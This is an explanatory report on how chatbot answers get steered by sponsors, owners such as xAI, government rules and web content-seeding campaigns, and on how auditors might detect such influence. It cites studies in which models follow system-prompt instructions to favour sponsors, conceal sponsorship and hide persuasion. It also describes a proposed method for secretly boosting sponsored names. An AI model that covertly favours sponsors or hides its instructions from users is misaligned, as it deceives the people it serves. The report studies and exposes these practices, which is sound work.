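A has the better chance despite its lower bid, because its laptop suits the question better. The system multiplies each score by a random number, and the higher product wins. If the random numbers are 1 for A and 0.9 for B, the products are 3.6 and 2.16, so A wins. A pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is 2.16 / 0.9 = $2.40. Since a winner's own bid does not set its price, neither company gains by bidding less than the place is worth to it.

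ChatGPT's existing advertisements use a similar method. According to Qiu and Mei, OpenAI documents a second-price auction weighted by relevance, in which the runner-up's bid sets the price. In its simplest form, with no random draw, A would win with a score of 3.6 against 2.4 and pay 2.4 / 0.9 = $2.67. A company that already runs such auctions could use them to sell places inside its answers if it had a reliable way to get the winner's name into the text.

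*AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for making a chatbot more likely to mention sponsored names. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and then choosing one. AdSteer changes nothing until the model begins to write a sponsored name, and then raises the probability of the pieces that would complete the name. It multiplies their probabilities by eᵇ, where b is the strength of the push, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

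Suppose the maker of a laptop called the Aurora Book Pro has paid for mentions. The model has written "Aurora Book", and the next word has a 20% chance of being "Pro" and an 80% chance of being something else, such as the name of a cheaper version. With b = 1.39, the weight of "Pro" rises fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8, while the total weight of the alternatives stays at 0.8, so the chance of "Pro" becomes 50%. A small additional network adjusts the strength of the push at each step and lets it fade, so that the sentence still reads naturally.

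AdSteer is a research proposal, and no company is known to use it. It changes neither the weights nor the system prompt, so if a host added it to an open-weight model, a researcher who downloaded the same model and examined every weight would find no sign of it.

Commercial hosts also have practical reasons to leave the weights unchanged. As Lin and colleagues point out, a company that trained a model to promote its advertisers would have to retrain it whenever the list of advertisers changed. Putting the advertisement in the prompt is much simpler, although the model may then leave out the brand or alter its name. A host with 100,000 frequently changing advertisers would probably choose a method it could change from one conversation to the next. Retraining would be better suited to a long-term deal with a single large sponsor.

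### Do models obey a sponsor?

The simplest way to steer an answer is to add a request to the model's system prompt. In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, a suggestion there was enough to make most models favour the expensive sponsored flight. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's existing bias for or against an airline could not explain the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

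In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Those replies did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the models least willing to recommend the expensive flight in the first experiment, concealed the sponsorship in 98% of these replies, though it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably. The researchers found no false statements about either flight in any model's replies, so fact-checking the replies would not have exposed the steering.

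Another test involved a user in financial trouble and a system prompt that promoted payday lenders, whose very expensive short-term loans were likely to harm the user. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested these lenders in at most 1% of replies, while every other model tested did so in at least 60%.

An honest host may also have trouble making a model ignore sponsors. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more, at rates above 90%.

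In *Just Ask for a Table*, Andreas Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models. These models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 53.0% for two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models ranged from 17% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. They also promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials.

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself make the model less likely to favour a sponsor. A start-up that builds a free travel assistant on an open-weight Qwen model could use the system prompt to tell the model to recommend its sponsors' flights, and its users would be no better protected than if it had used GPT-4o. Programmers who pay to use OpenAI's models through its API write their own instructions and see no advertisements, but they still depend on OpenAI not to add hidden instructions.

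Users of someone else's chatbot can try to counter its instructions. Maier and colleagues added four different requests to the user's message, none longer than thirty tokens:

| Request added by the user | Sponsored recommendations, ten open-weight models |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
| Choose the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
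| List every flight in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The table request worked best, but it also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction worked nearly as well by itself, so the experiment does not show that the table made the difference. The protection may come from stating a clear criterion, which is easy for a traveller who cares mainly about price. It is harder for the student, who has to weigh a laptop's price against its screen, battery and reliability, and harder still for a voter comparing tax plans. The researchers tried these requests only on the flight task, so nobody knows how well they would protect the borrower from payday lenders.

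The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because both teams used another language model to classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same replies to three different judges, the rate of sponsored recommendations without any added request ranged from 47% to 71%. The results for concealment varied even more, from 5% of replies with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to 33% with GPT-4o, which the original study also used. The effect of the table request varied much less, as it reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations to between 1.0% and 1.9% with all three judges.

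The newest model in the repeat study dates from April 2026, and developers may since have trained their models to handle sponsors differently. But Wu and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that progress alone will fix the problem, because larger models treated users better in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families but worse in the Grok family and in three open-weight families, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama.

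### Advertisements that the model reads

If an advertisement's text reaches the model, it can influence an answer even without an instruction to favour the sponsor. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study, *Ad-verse Effects*, that researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November. They gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, each with a choice of treatments. In some trials, they added only a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case.

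Qiu and Mei found that, across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it, a difference of 12.6 percentage points. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. The models evidently did not disregard the advertisement even though it was labeled. In a sample of free-text answers, only 29.9% explicitly mentioned the advertisement.

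Most of the shift was between medically appropriate treatments. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs, and the researchers did not study whether patients or doctors acted on the advice. The harm to any one patient might therefore be small. But a manufacturer would gain much from becoming the usual choice among several good drugs, and a doctor reviewing the answers one at a time would find nothing to correct.

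The study shows why it matters to keep advertisements out of the system that writes a chatbot's answers. If a host let users ask the chatbot about an advertisement, and passed its text to the model for that purpose, the advertisement could affect the rest of the conversation even if nobody intended it to. Displaying advertisements separately from answers would not prevent this. The study does not describe ChatGPT's current advertisements, which OpenAI keeps out of the system that writes answers and away from health questions.

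Advertisements can also reach a model through the tools it uses. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of advertising on few of the open tool servers they surveyed, but 226 returned advertisements when queried. The operators of about half of these servers had inserted the advertisements themselves. The researchers identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents, but only ten servers mentioned one in their public descriptions. The count of 226 is a minimum, because another 159,724 servers required credentials and may show advertisements only to their own users.

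The servers often adapted their advertisements to the request. When the researchers repeated a query, the advertisements overlapped by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the query's purpose, for example from general information to buying, reduced the overlap by 0.40. A student who asks an assistant to buy a laptop may therefore get different paid links from one who asks how laptops work.

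Disclosure of who had paid did not adapt in the same way. In 42.2% of the advertisements, the researchers found no sponsored label, advertiser's name, reason for showing the advertisement, statement of the commercial relationship or separation from ordinary results. Nearly two thirds of the links also hid their destination. Many were affiliate links, which pay the server's operator a commission if the user buys something. Some of these may lead to products the operator would have listed anyway, so a paid link does not prove that anyone changed the recommendation.

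Operators may have a reason to leave advertisements unlabelled, because those who label them honestly could lose sales to those who don't. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those endorsed by the shopping platform.

Running an open-weight model at home does not protect users from advertisements in tool results, because the tool's operator inserts them before the results reach the model. Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard field to tool results that identifies each paid item, its advertiser and the link's destination. The program that connects the model to its tools could then show this information to the user, whether or not the model mentioned it. This would work equally well with open and closed models, but it would depend on operators declaring their advertisements truthfully.

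## How owners, governments and political groups influence answers

An advertiser has to pay for a place in a chatbot's answers, but the chatbot's owner can order changes to the answers, and a government can require changes by law. Political groups that can do neither can still publish web pages and hope that chatbots repeat the content.

### Owners

The best-documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, an instruction in Grok's system prompt briefly made it ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users saw the instruction mentioned in the part of its reasoning that Grok displays. xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

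On 14 May, Grok began writing about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions on other subjects. This went on for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, and users noticed because the statements were off topic. xAI attributed the episode to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted by IT-Online.

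xAI did not name the person responsible or explain exactly what the change was. Grok claimed that its prompt had told it to accept the genocide story as real and to mention it even in unrelated answers. But *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* cautions that a chatbot is not a reliable witness to its own instructions. If xAI's account is accurate, one person was able to change the political answers of a chatbot with millions of users. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that this person got around a review process that already existed. xAI promised stricter checks, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on the website GitHub.

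The May change came to light quickly because it affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have had reason to suspect it. Grok also posts many of its replies publicly on the social network X, so users could compare strange answers within hours. Users can't compare answers this way when their conversations with a chatbot are private.

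By July, xAI was publishing Grok's prompts, so Neumann and colleagues could trace how the company added a line about politically incorrect claims and soon deleted it. While the line was in place, Grok posted racist and antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler. However, xAI's apology mostly blamed a separate update to the software around the model, which it said had led Grok to echo extremist posts for 16 hours. Someone reading only the published prompt would not have learned about that update.

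Later that month, users noticed that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. The searches appeared among the steps Grok displayed, although the published prompt contained no instruction to run them. xAI explained that Grok had looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. As Peter points out, this behaviour shows how easily a chatbot could serve as propaganda, whether or not anyone intended it. If nobody intended it, the behaviour was bias rather than steering, but in either case a user who asked about immigration would have got Musk's views.

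Meta changed the political balance of its models more openly. According to Peter, the company announced in 2025 that its newest open model would accommodate conservative views more than earlier versions and come closer to Grok's political leaning. Meta presented this as removing a left-wing bias, while others saw an attempt by Mark Zuckerberg to please the Trump administration. Peter thinks Meta probably made the change through fine-tuning, though it has not disclosed the details. Although Meta published the weights, it still decided how its model should discuss politics, and people who disliked the result could not undo it by deleting a line from a prompt.

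People learned of all these changes because the effects were conspicuous, the chatbot displayed its reasoning or the company announced them. It is hard to tell from these cases how often owners make changes that go undetected. xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, which helps, but it does so voluntarily, and outsiders cannot confirm that the company is running the same prompts.

### Governments

China regulates chatbot answers directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require these services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security or harms the country's image, as well as obscenity, ethnic hatred and the promotion of terrorism. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not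 to those that only develop it or use it internally. A service that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

The rules require more than filtering out forbidden answers before users see them. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities.

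A technical standard that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024 set out how companies should test their models. It called for two sets of at least 500 questions each:

| Questions | Required result |
|---|---|
| Ones the model should refuse | It refuses at least 95% |
| Ones the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history | It refuses no more than 5% |

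Under the second test, a company cannot comply by making its model avoid politics altogether. The model has to discuss China's political system in answers that satisfy the rules on content. This requires control over what the model says on the subject, which is closer to steering than a refusal is.

The Chinese government says that the rules give equal weight to development and security. Some prohibitions, such as the ban on promoting terrorism, would be uncontroversial in most countries. Critics call the system censorship because its ban on harming the country's image can cover ordinary criticism of the government. Peter compares today's contests over chatbots to the licensing of printing presses in sixteenth-century Europe. In England, licensing gave a London guild a near-monopoly on printing that lasted almost two centuries. Press licences applied to printers, and China's rules similarly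 apply to chatbot providers. Someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model doesn't have to follow the rules, but still gets any behaviour the developer trained into the weights to comply with them.

The United States has used its purchasing power to influence language models. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model puts accuracy first and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The White House's budget office, OMB, repeated both principles in its guidance of 11 December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

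The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, with a large exception for judgments that the user asks for or that are "readily accessible to the end user". Read literally, the rule would prohibit a company from hiding a partisan instruction in its system prompt but might allow the same instruction if the company showed it to users. The word "intentionally" also makes violations hard to prove, since a developer can attribute a slant to its training data.

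The order binds agencies and affects developers only through their government contracts. Government Executive (2025) reports that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and that the guidance also calls for changes to existing contracts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for including the principles in its own contracts. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that national security systems are exempt, though the guidance encourages compliance.

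To check a model, agencies can ask for documents such as training summaries and evaluation scores. CDO Magazine reports that the guidance tells them not to request model weights. The government has therefore chosen to judge neutrality mostly from what sellers disclose, rather than request the kind of access that supporters of open-weight models recommend. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts only weakly.

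Supporters present the order as a defence of accuracy. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when asked for pictures of them. Critics object that if a government decides which judgments count as ideological, it can push developers towards its own judgments. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, gave them some support by saying the order was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion. But Axios observes that the guidance is less political than the order. The guidance uses the word "woke" only when citing the order's title, and otherwise reads much like the government's rules for other high-risk contracts.

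The order could affect what chatbots tell the public even though it does not regulate those answers. A developer that sells one model to everyone may prefer to adjust that model rather than maintain a separate version for the government. China's rules deliberately cover public services, and a company that breaks them risks losing the right to operate, whereas an American company that ignores the order risks losing federal customers.

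### Outside groups

Groups that control neither a model nor a government department can resort to content seeding. The largest known example is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder reports that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that a research group, the American Sunlight Project, had earlier warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. The group inferred this from how the network operated, since no contract or order stating the aim has become public.

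In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about one of every three responses, according to Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), another audit, found much less disinformation. It put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. In an article published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the writer tried two of NewsGuard's stories on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots dismissed them as false. The writer called this test anecdotal, and the developers may have corrected those answers after NewsGuard published its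 findings.

The two audits asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked about each story in three ways, including a leading question and a request like one a propagandist might make. It also started from stories the network had promoted. Some were so obscure that a search would turn up few reliable pages contradicting them.

Researchers call such a gap a data void, and Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, not manipulation of the models, explained the references to Kremlin-linked sites in their audit. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also examined data voids in chatbots that cite Russian state media. If this explanation is right, seeding should have little effect on answers about two candidates' tax plans, which newspapers cover in detail, but more effect on answers about a rumour that nobody else has reported. Seeding can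 still do harm, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing such a rumour. The explanation suggests that publishing reliable information on the same subject would help.

Israel's campaign is better documented because American law requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register and disclose their contracts. Clock Tower X, a firm owned by Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026). Its contract, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, provides for websites "to deliver [generative pre-trained transformer] framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that the sites were meant to influence chatbots, but said the work was transparent and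 the content factual.

The $46.5 million that news reports often give as the contract's value covers more than influencing chatbots. A contract update that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, or $31.5 million in total. Adding the $15 million that the firm had received by March gives $46.5 million. The update labels every payment "Digital Advertising", describes the purpose as a campaign against antisemitism and does not mention chatbots. Responsible Statecraft reports that the original agreement also called for at least 80% of the content to be tailored to young audiences on services such as TikTok and YouTube, with a target of 50 million views a month.

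Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Parscale's team built nine websites for the seeding, and a simulated AI platform to test what kind of page a chatbot would be likely to pick up. Pages did best when they cited solid sources, used a factual tone and had a clear structure. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew did the technical work, said that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but well-organised pages are more likely to be retrieved when someone asks a question.

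A second contractor, Piro, went further in August 2026. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) found that Piro's website for a "Hanover Institute for Public Policy" had published 124 reports in nine days. The institute does not seem to exist as a legal entity. All but one of the headlines opened with a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reported that a detection tool classified three of the reports as written by AI. Piro's co-founder said the firm's job was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record.

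The reports cite real sources such as the World Bank and Amnesty International, and influence readers mainly through framing. Their response to human rights groups' findings of genocide or apartheid is that no court has reached a verdict. The Guardian counted this formula in 20 of them. A chatbot that checked each sentence for accuracy might find little to reject.

Journalists have tested whether chatbots use this material, with mixed results. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* reported the clearest success for Clock Tower X. According to Calcalist, Politico found citations of the Hanover Institute. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT for the institute's new research, the answer linked to four reports but included a warning about controversy over the institute's funding.

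| Test, 2026 | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner, March | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Did not cite Clock Tower X's sites |
| Axios, April | ChatGPT | Did not cite Clock Tower X's sites |
| Drop Site, July | Perplexity, Copilot | Both cited Clock Tower X's sites |
| Politico, August | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Both cited the Hanover Institute |
| The Guardian, August | ChatGPT | Linked to Hanover Institute reports when asked for them, with a warning |

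In its most striking test, Drop Site asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia, one of Clock Tower X's sites. This shows that a chatbot can cite seeded pages, but not that the pages changed its answer, because Perplexity might have said yes without them. Measuring their effect would require asking the question many times, with and without Allyvia in the search results. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with fabricated pages about brands, but the journalists could not control what the chatbots retrieved.

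Seeded pages can also enter the training data, where their influence would be harder to trace because the chatbot would not cite them. The Guardian found 294 entries for Clock Tower X's sites in the July index of Common Crawl. That is more than the 250 documents that can install a backdoor, but these are ordinary articles not designed to do so. Developers' filters may also remove most of them before training. If they survived at the 5.5% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for pages with comments, about 16 would remain. Articles written to look like careful research might be more likely to pass the filters.

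The Israeli government has reason to doubt that the campaign it paid for achieved its aim. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher who has followed the campaign, told The Guardian that Parscale was succeeding in influencing chatbots but not in changing American opinion. Israeli officials have told journalists that Israel's wider public relations effort failed.

### Which routes open weights would block

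People who run an open-weight model themselves are safe from changes like the one made to Grok in May 2025, when an instruction in the prompt for the bot on X led it to lecture users about South Africa. If xAI had published the weights of the underlying model, someone running it at home with their own prompt would not have received those lectures. A government order requiring hosts to add an instruction or filter answers would also not affect people running their own copy, at least with any model they had already downloaded.

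Running a model at home does not remove a bias in its weights. A Chinese developer could, in principle, censor its own app with a filter and release an uncensored model. But the duty to correct a model by retraining it and the requirement that it answer political questions acceptably both give the developer reasons to change the weights themselves. Users can fine-tune a model to undo such changes, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's. Peter warns that fine-tuning has limits, because the original training data shapes much of what a model says, and that it may become harder as companies get better at controlling their models.

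Content seeding affects both open and closed models. All ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit repeated some of the network's false claims, including Meta AI and Mistral's Le Chat, whose makers also publish open-weight models. Developers of both kinds of model train on Common Crawl, and both kinds can retrieve the same web pages. People who run their own model can turn off web search or limit it to sites they trust, but they then lose access to much recent information.

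One advantage of open weights against seeding is that old versions remain available. A model downloaded in July 2026 cannot have learned from the Hanover Institute's reports, because Piro published them in August. Researchers could compare its answers with those of a later version, although the developer would probably have changed other things between the two. When a company withdraws an old version of a closed model, outsiders can no longer make this comparison.

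On the other hand, people who leave a large chatbot service also lose its defences against low-quality sources. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude shows users such sources and tries to make these cases less likely. When Drop Site asked about news from another of Clock Tower X's sites, the answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli influence campaign, while those from Perplexity and Copilot did not. Each of these sites carries a notice naming the State of Israel, but someone who connects a small open-weight model to a search engine will see the notice only if the model's answer includes it or they open the page.

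## Whether influence can be detected from the answers

Most of the known changes to Grok became public because its answers were off topic or because it displayed the steps it took to reach them. A company that sold recommendations would try to avoid both. A student asking about laptops would see an ordinary answer and could not tell from its wording whether a manufacturer had paid for the recommendation.

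### What users notice

The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues measured what people noticed as well as what they chose. The participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each picked one title from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers ran two studies in early 2026 and preregistered both, which means that they recorded their predictions and methods in advance. About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop:

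| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that shows sponsored books first but describes every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

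People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Each participant in the chatbot versions talked to one of five models, including the open-weight DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The effect did not differ significantly between models.

Detection accuracy reflects both whether participants noticed bias and whether they identified the sponsored books. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who had noticed some named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, so detection accuracy was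 0.223 × 0.801 = 17.9%. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. The scores are low mainly because most participants noticed no bias, as those who did usually named sponsored books.

Some people also report bias when nobody is trying to persuade them. Judging from the published figures, about one participant in ten did so with the search engine and with the neutral chatbot, and these people named sponsored books at close to the rate of guessing. The share who complained about the concealed persuasion, 14.6%, is not much higher. A regulator who only counted complaints would have trouble telling a chatbot that conceals its persuasion from one that just lists sponsored books first.

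Hiding the persuasion roughly halved the sponsor's gain. Compared with random choice, the persuading chatbot won the sponsor about 41 extra choices per 100 customers, and the chatbot that hid its intent won about 21. The models concealed their aim partly by promoting less. They tailored their descriptions to the customer less often and largely stopped giving the other books short, flat descriptions. A company that wants to stay unnoticed therefore has to accept less influence, though it still keeps a large amount.

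The conversations in which people chose sponsored books differed mostly in how the chatbot described the alternatives. Caveats and warnings about the other books were the strongest predictor, followed by perfunctory descriptions of them. False claims were rare. This steering is hard to detect in a single conversation. If a chatbot tells the student that the cheaper laptop is "adequate, though some owners mention the keyboard", the student doesn't know how it would have described that laptop without a sponsor. Salvi and colleagues could measure the difference because they chose the sponsored books at random and averaged over hundreds of conversations.

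Participants were not alerted by disappointment with their books either. They could exchange their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it in every version, with no significant differences. When the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, most people who had chosen to keep their book still did. The share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion versions and by 1.2 points with the search engine.

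*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that wove advertisements into its answers on any subject. The researchers built it on OpenAI's models. It worked out a user's interests from the conversation, picked one of ten products related to the topic and mentioned it in the reply. The 179 participants used a version without advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements or one with a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49.15% did not notice any advertisements. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none, but found the practice manipulative and intrusive once they learned of it. Two of the researchers later reported in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) that many participants felt the chatbot had affected their decisions.

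Very few participants clicked on the disclosure. Several asked the chatbot about the advertisements instead, but this is not a reliable test because a host that hides a sponsor can also instruct the model to deny having one.

Both experiments probably differ from ordinary use in ways that affect how much people notice. Salvi and colleagues asked participants directly about bias, which may have raised suspicions they would not otherwise have had. But the books cost $10 or less and the task took about 11 minutes, so people had little reason to be careful. The student might check several reviews before buying a $1,000 laptop. Someone who uses the same chatbot for months might also learn to recognise the brands it recommends most often, or might come to trust it more.

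The 35.1% for the labelled version may understate what participants noticed, because the researchers suggest that some saw the labels but did not think of a labelled promotion as bias. Tang and colleagues had only about 60 people in each group, so the true share who overlook a disclosed advertisement could easily be ten points higher or lower than they found. Their experiment measured opinions of the answers, not purchases.

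### The missing baseline

A researcher can collect thousands of answers, while a user may see only one, but the researcher also needs to know how the chatbot would answer without a sponsor. If a chatbot recommends an expensive laptop in 60% of its answers, an outsider can measure that rate quite precisely. Without a sponsor, the rate might be 40%, or it might still be 60% because reviewers like the laptop. Only the company can run its chatbot without the sponsor's intervention and measure the difference.

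In the laboratory studies of whether models obey sponsors, the researchers wrote the system prompts themselves, so they could delete the sponsor and ask again. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with ChatGPT. In response to OpenAI's promise of answer independence, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects that without access to the training data or the fine-tuning, users cannot check whether the company has adjusted answers to favour a product. Clear labels on the separate advertisements don't show whether the answers have been adjusted. An auditor can record a newspaper page or a television broadcast, but chatbots have no equivalent fixed output. *Advertising in AI systems* points out that what they produce is personalised, changes from one moment to the next and has no clear provenance.

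A large survey of ChatGPT's advertisements shows how hard it is to detect influence from the answers. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, from a company that sells search-marketing tools, found an advertisement on 25.94% of commercial prompts. Search Engine Land's *Study* reports that the survey used more than 50,000 prompts across 20 subject areas. In 96.37% of the placements, ChatGPT did not cite the advertiser among its sources. This at least rules out a crude arrangement in which every advertiser also gets a place in the answer.

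But the other 3.63% could be higher or lower than it would have been without the advertisements. About one advertisement in seven had nothing to do with the question, and ChatGPT wouldn't be expected to cite, for example, a mortgage site in an answer about shoes. To test answer independence, SE Ranking would have needed to know how often ChatGPT cited the same companies when they weren't advertising.

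Promises about what appears on screen, such as OpenAI's rule against advertisements in conversations about health or politics, are easier to check. SE Ranking reports advertisements on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts and on some in its "News & Politics" category, and anyone with an account can repeat the questions and look for them. These advertisements may not break OpenAI's rule, because commercial questions in those categories may fall outside what it counts as sensitive.

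### What outside auditors can do instead

An auditor without a baseline can instead compare a chatbot with its own past, by asking the same questions every week and looking for a jump in the answers. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* describes such a case. The marketing agency tracks how often ChatGPT mentions its clients, and it saw the pattern shift from 1 December 2025, before OpenAI announced advertising on 16 January. This is much weaker evidence than the "smoking gun" the agency called it, because companies often change their models and search systems, and any of those changes could alter which brands appear. A record over time can therefore show when the answers changed, but not why.

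A comparison group would make such a record more useful. Since ChatGPT displays its advertisements, an auditor can see which companies have started to buy them. Suppose ChatGPT's recommendation rate rises six percentage points over three months for companies that begin advertising, and four points for similar companies that don't. A general change in the model could explain four of the six points. The other two might also have an innocent cause, because companies often advertise when they launch a new product, and new products attract reviews. This method would also miss a secret sponsor that bought no advertisements.

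Simulated users allow a more controlled comparison. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa used them for *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026). According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic make-up. They collected 3,602 advertisements by 191 advertisers from 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations.

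Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so the odds for an account with $50,000 more were roughly a third as high (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question. They could not say whether the income gap was caused by advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or the simulated conversations.

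This audit tested who saw advertisements and where ChatGPT put them, and found the advertisements clearly separate from the text of the answer. That is evidence for OpenAI's account of how advertisements are displayed, but the audit did not test whether the answers themselves favoured the advertisers.

The same method could be extended to the answers. Pouryousef and colleagues describe an older audit of Google that compared each test account with an identical control account. Identical accounts sometimes get different results by chance, so the auditor needs to measure how often this happens before attributing other differences to personalisation. That audit found personalisation in 11.7% of results. For ChatGPT, an auditor could compare free accounts that show advertisements with free accounts that have opted out of them, and use a second group of opted-out accounts to measure chance variation.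 If only the accounts with advertisements received more recommendations of advertisers' products, that would suggest advertising had influenced the answers. If a sponsor had influenced the model's weights, however, all the accounts would receive answers with the same slant, and the comparison would not detect it.

Comparing a chatbot with its rivals has a different weakness, because models differ greatly from one another even under identical instructions, as they did in the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues. If two chatbots recommend a product at very different rates, an auditor cannot infer that their hosts gave them different instructions.

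Statisticians have also developed tests for whether a service has changed its model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same questions from two sources and measure how similar the texts are, both within each set and between the sets. They then shuffle the answers between the sets many times. If the real sets differ more than almost all of the shuffled ones, the two sources are probably not running the same model in the same way. The researchers tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 did not match those of the weights Meta had published.

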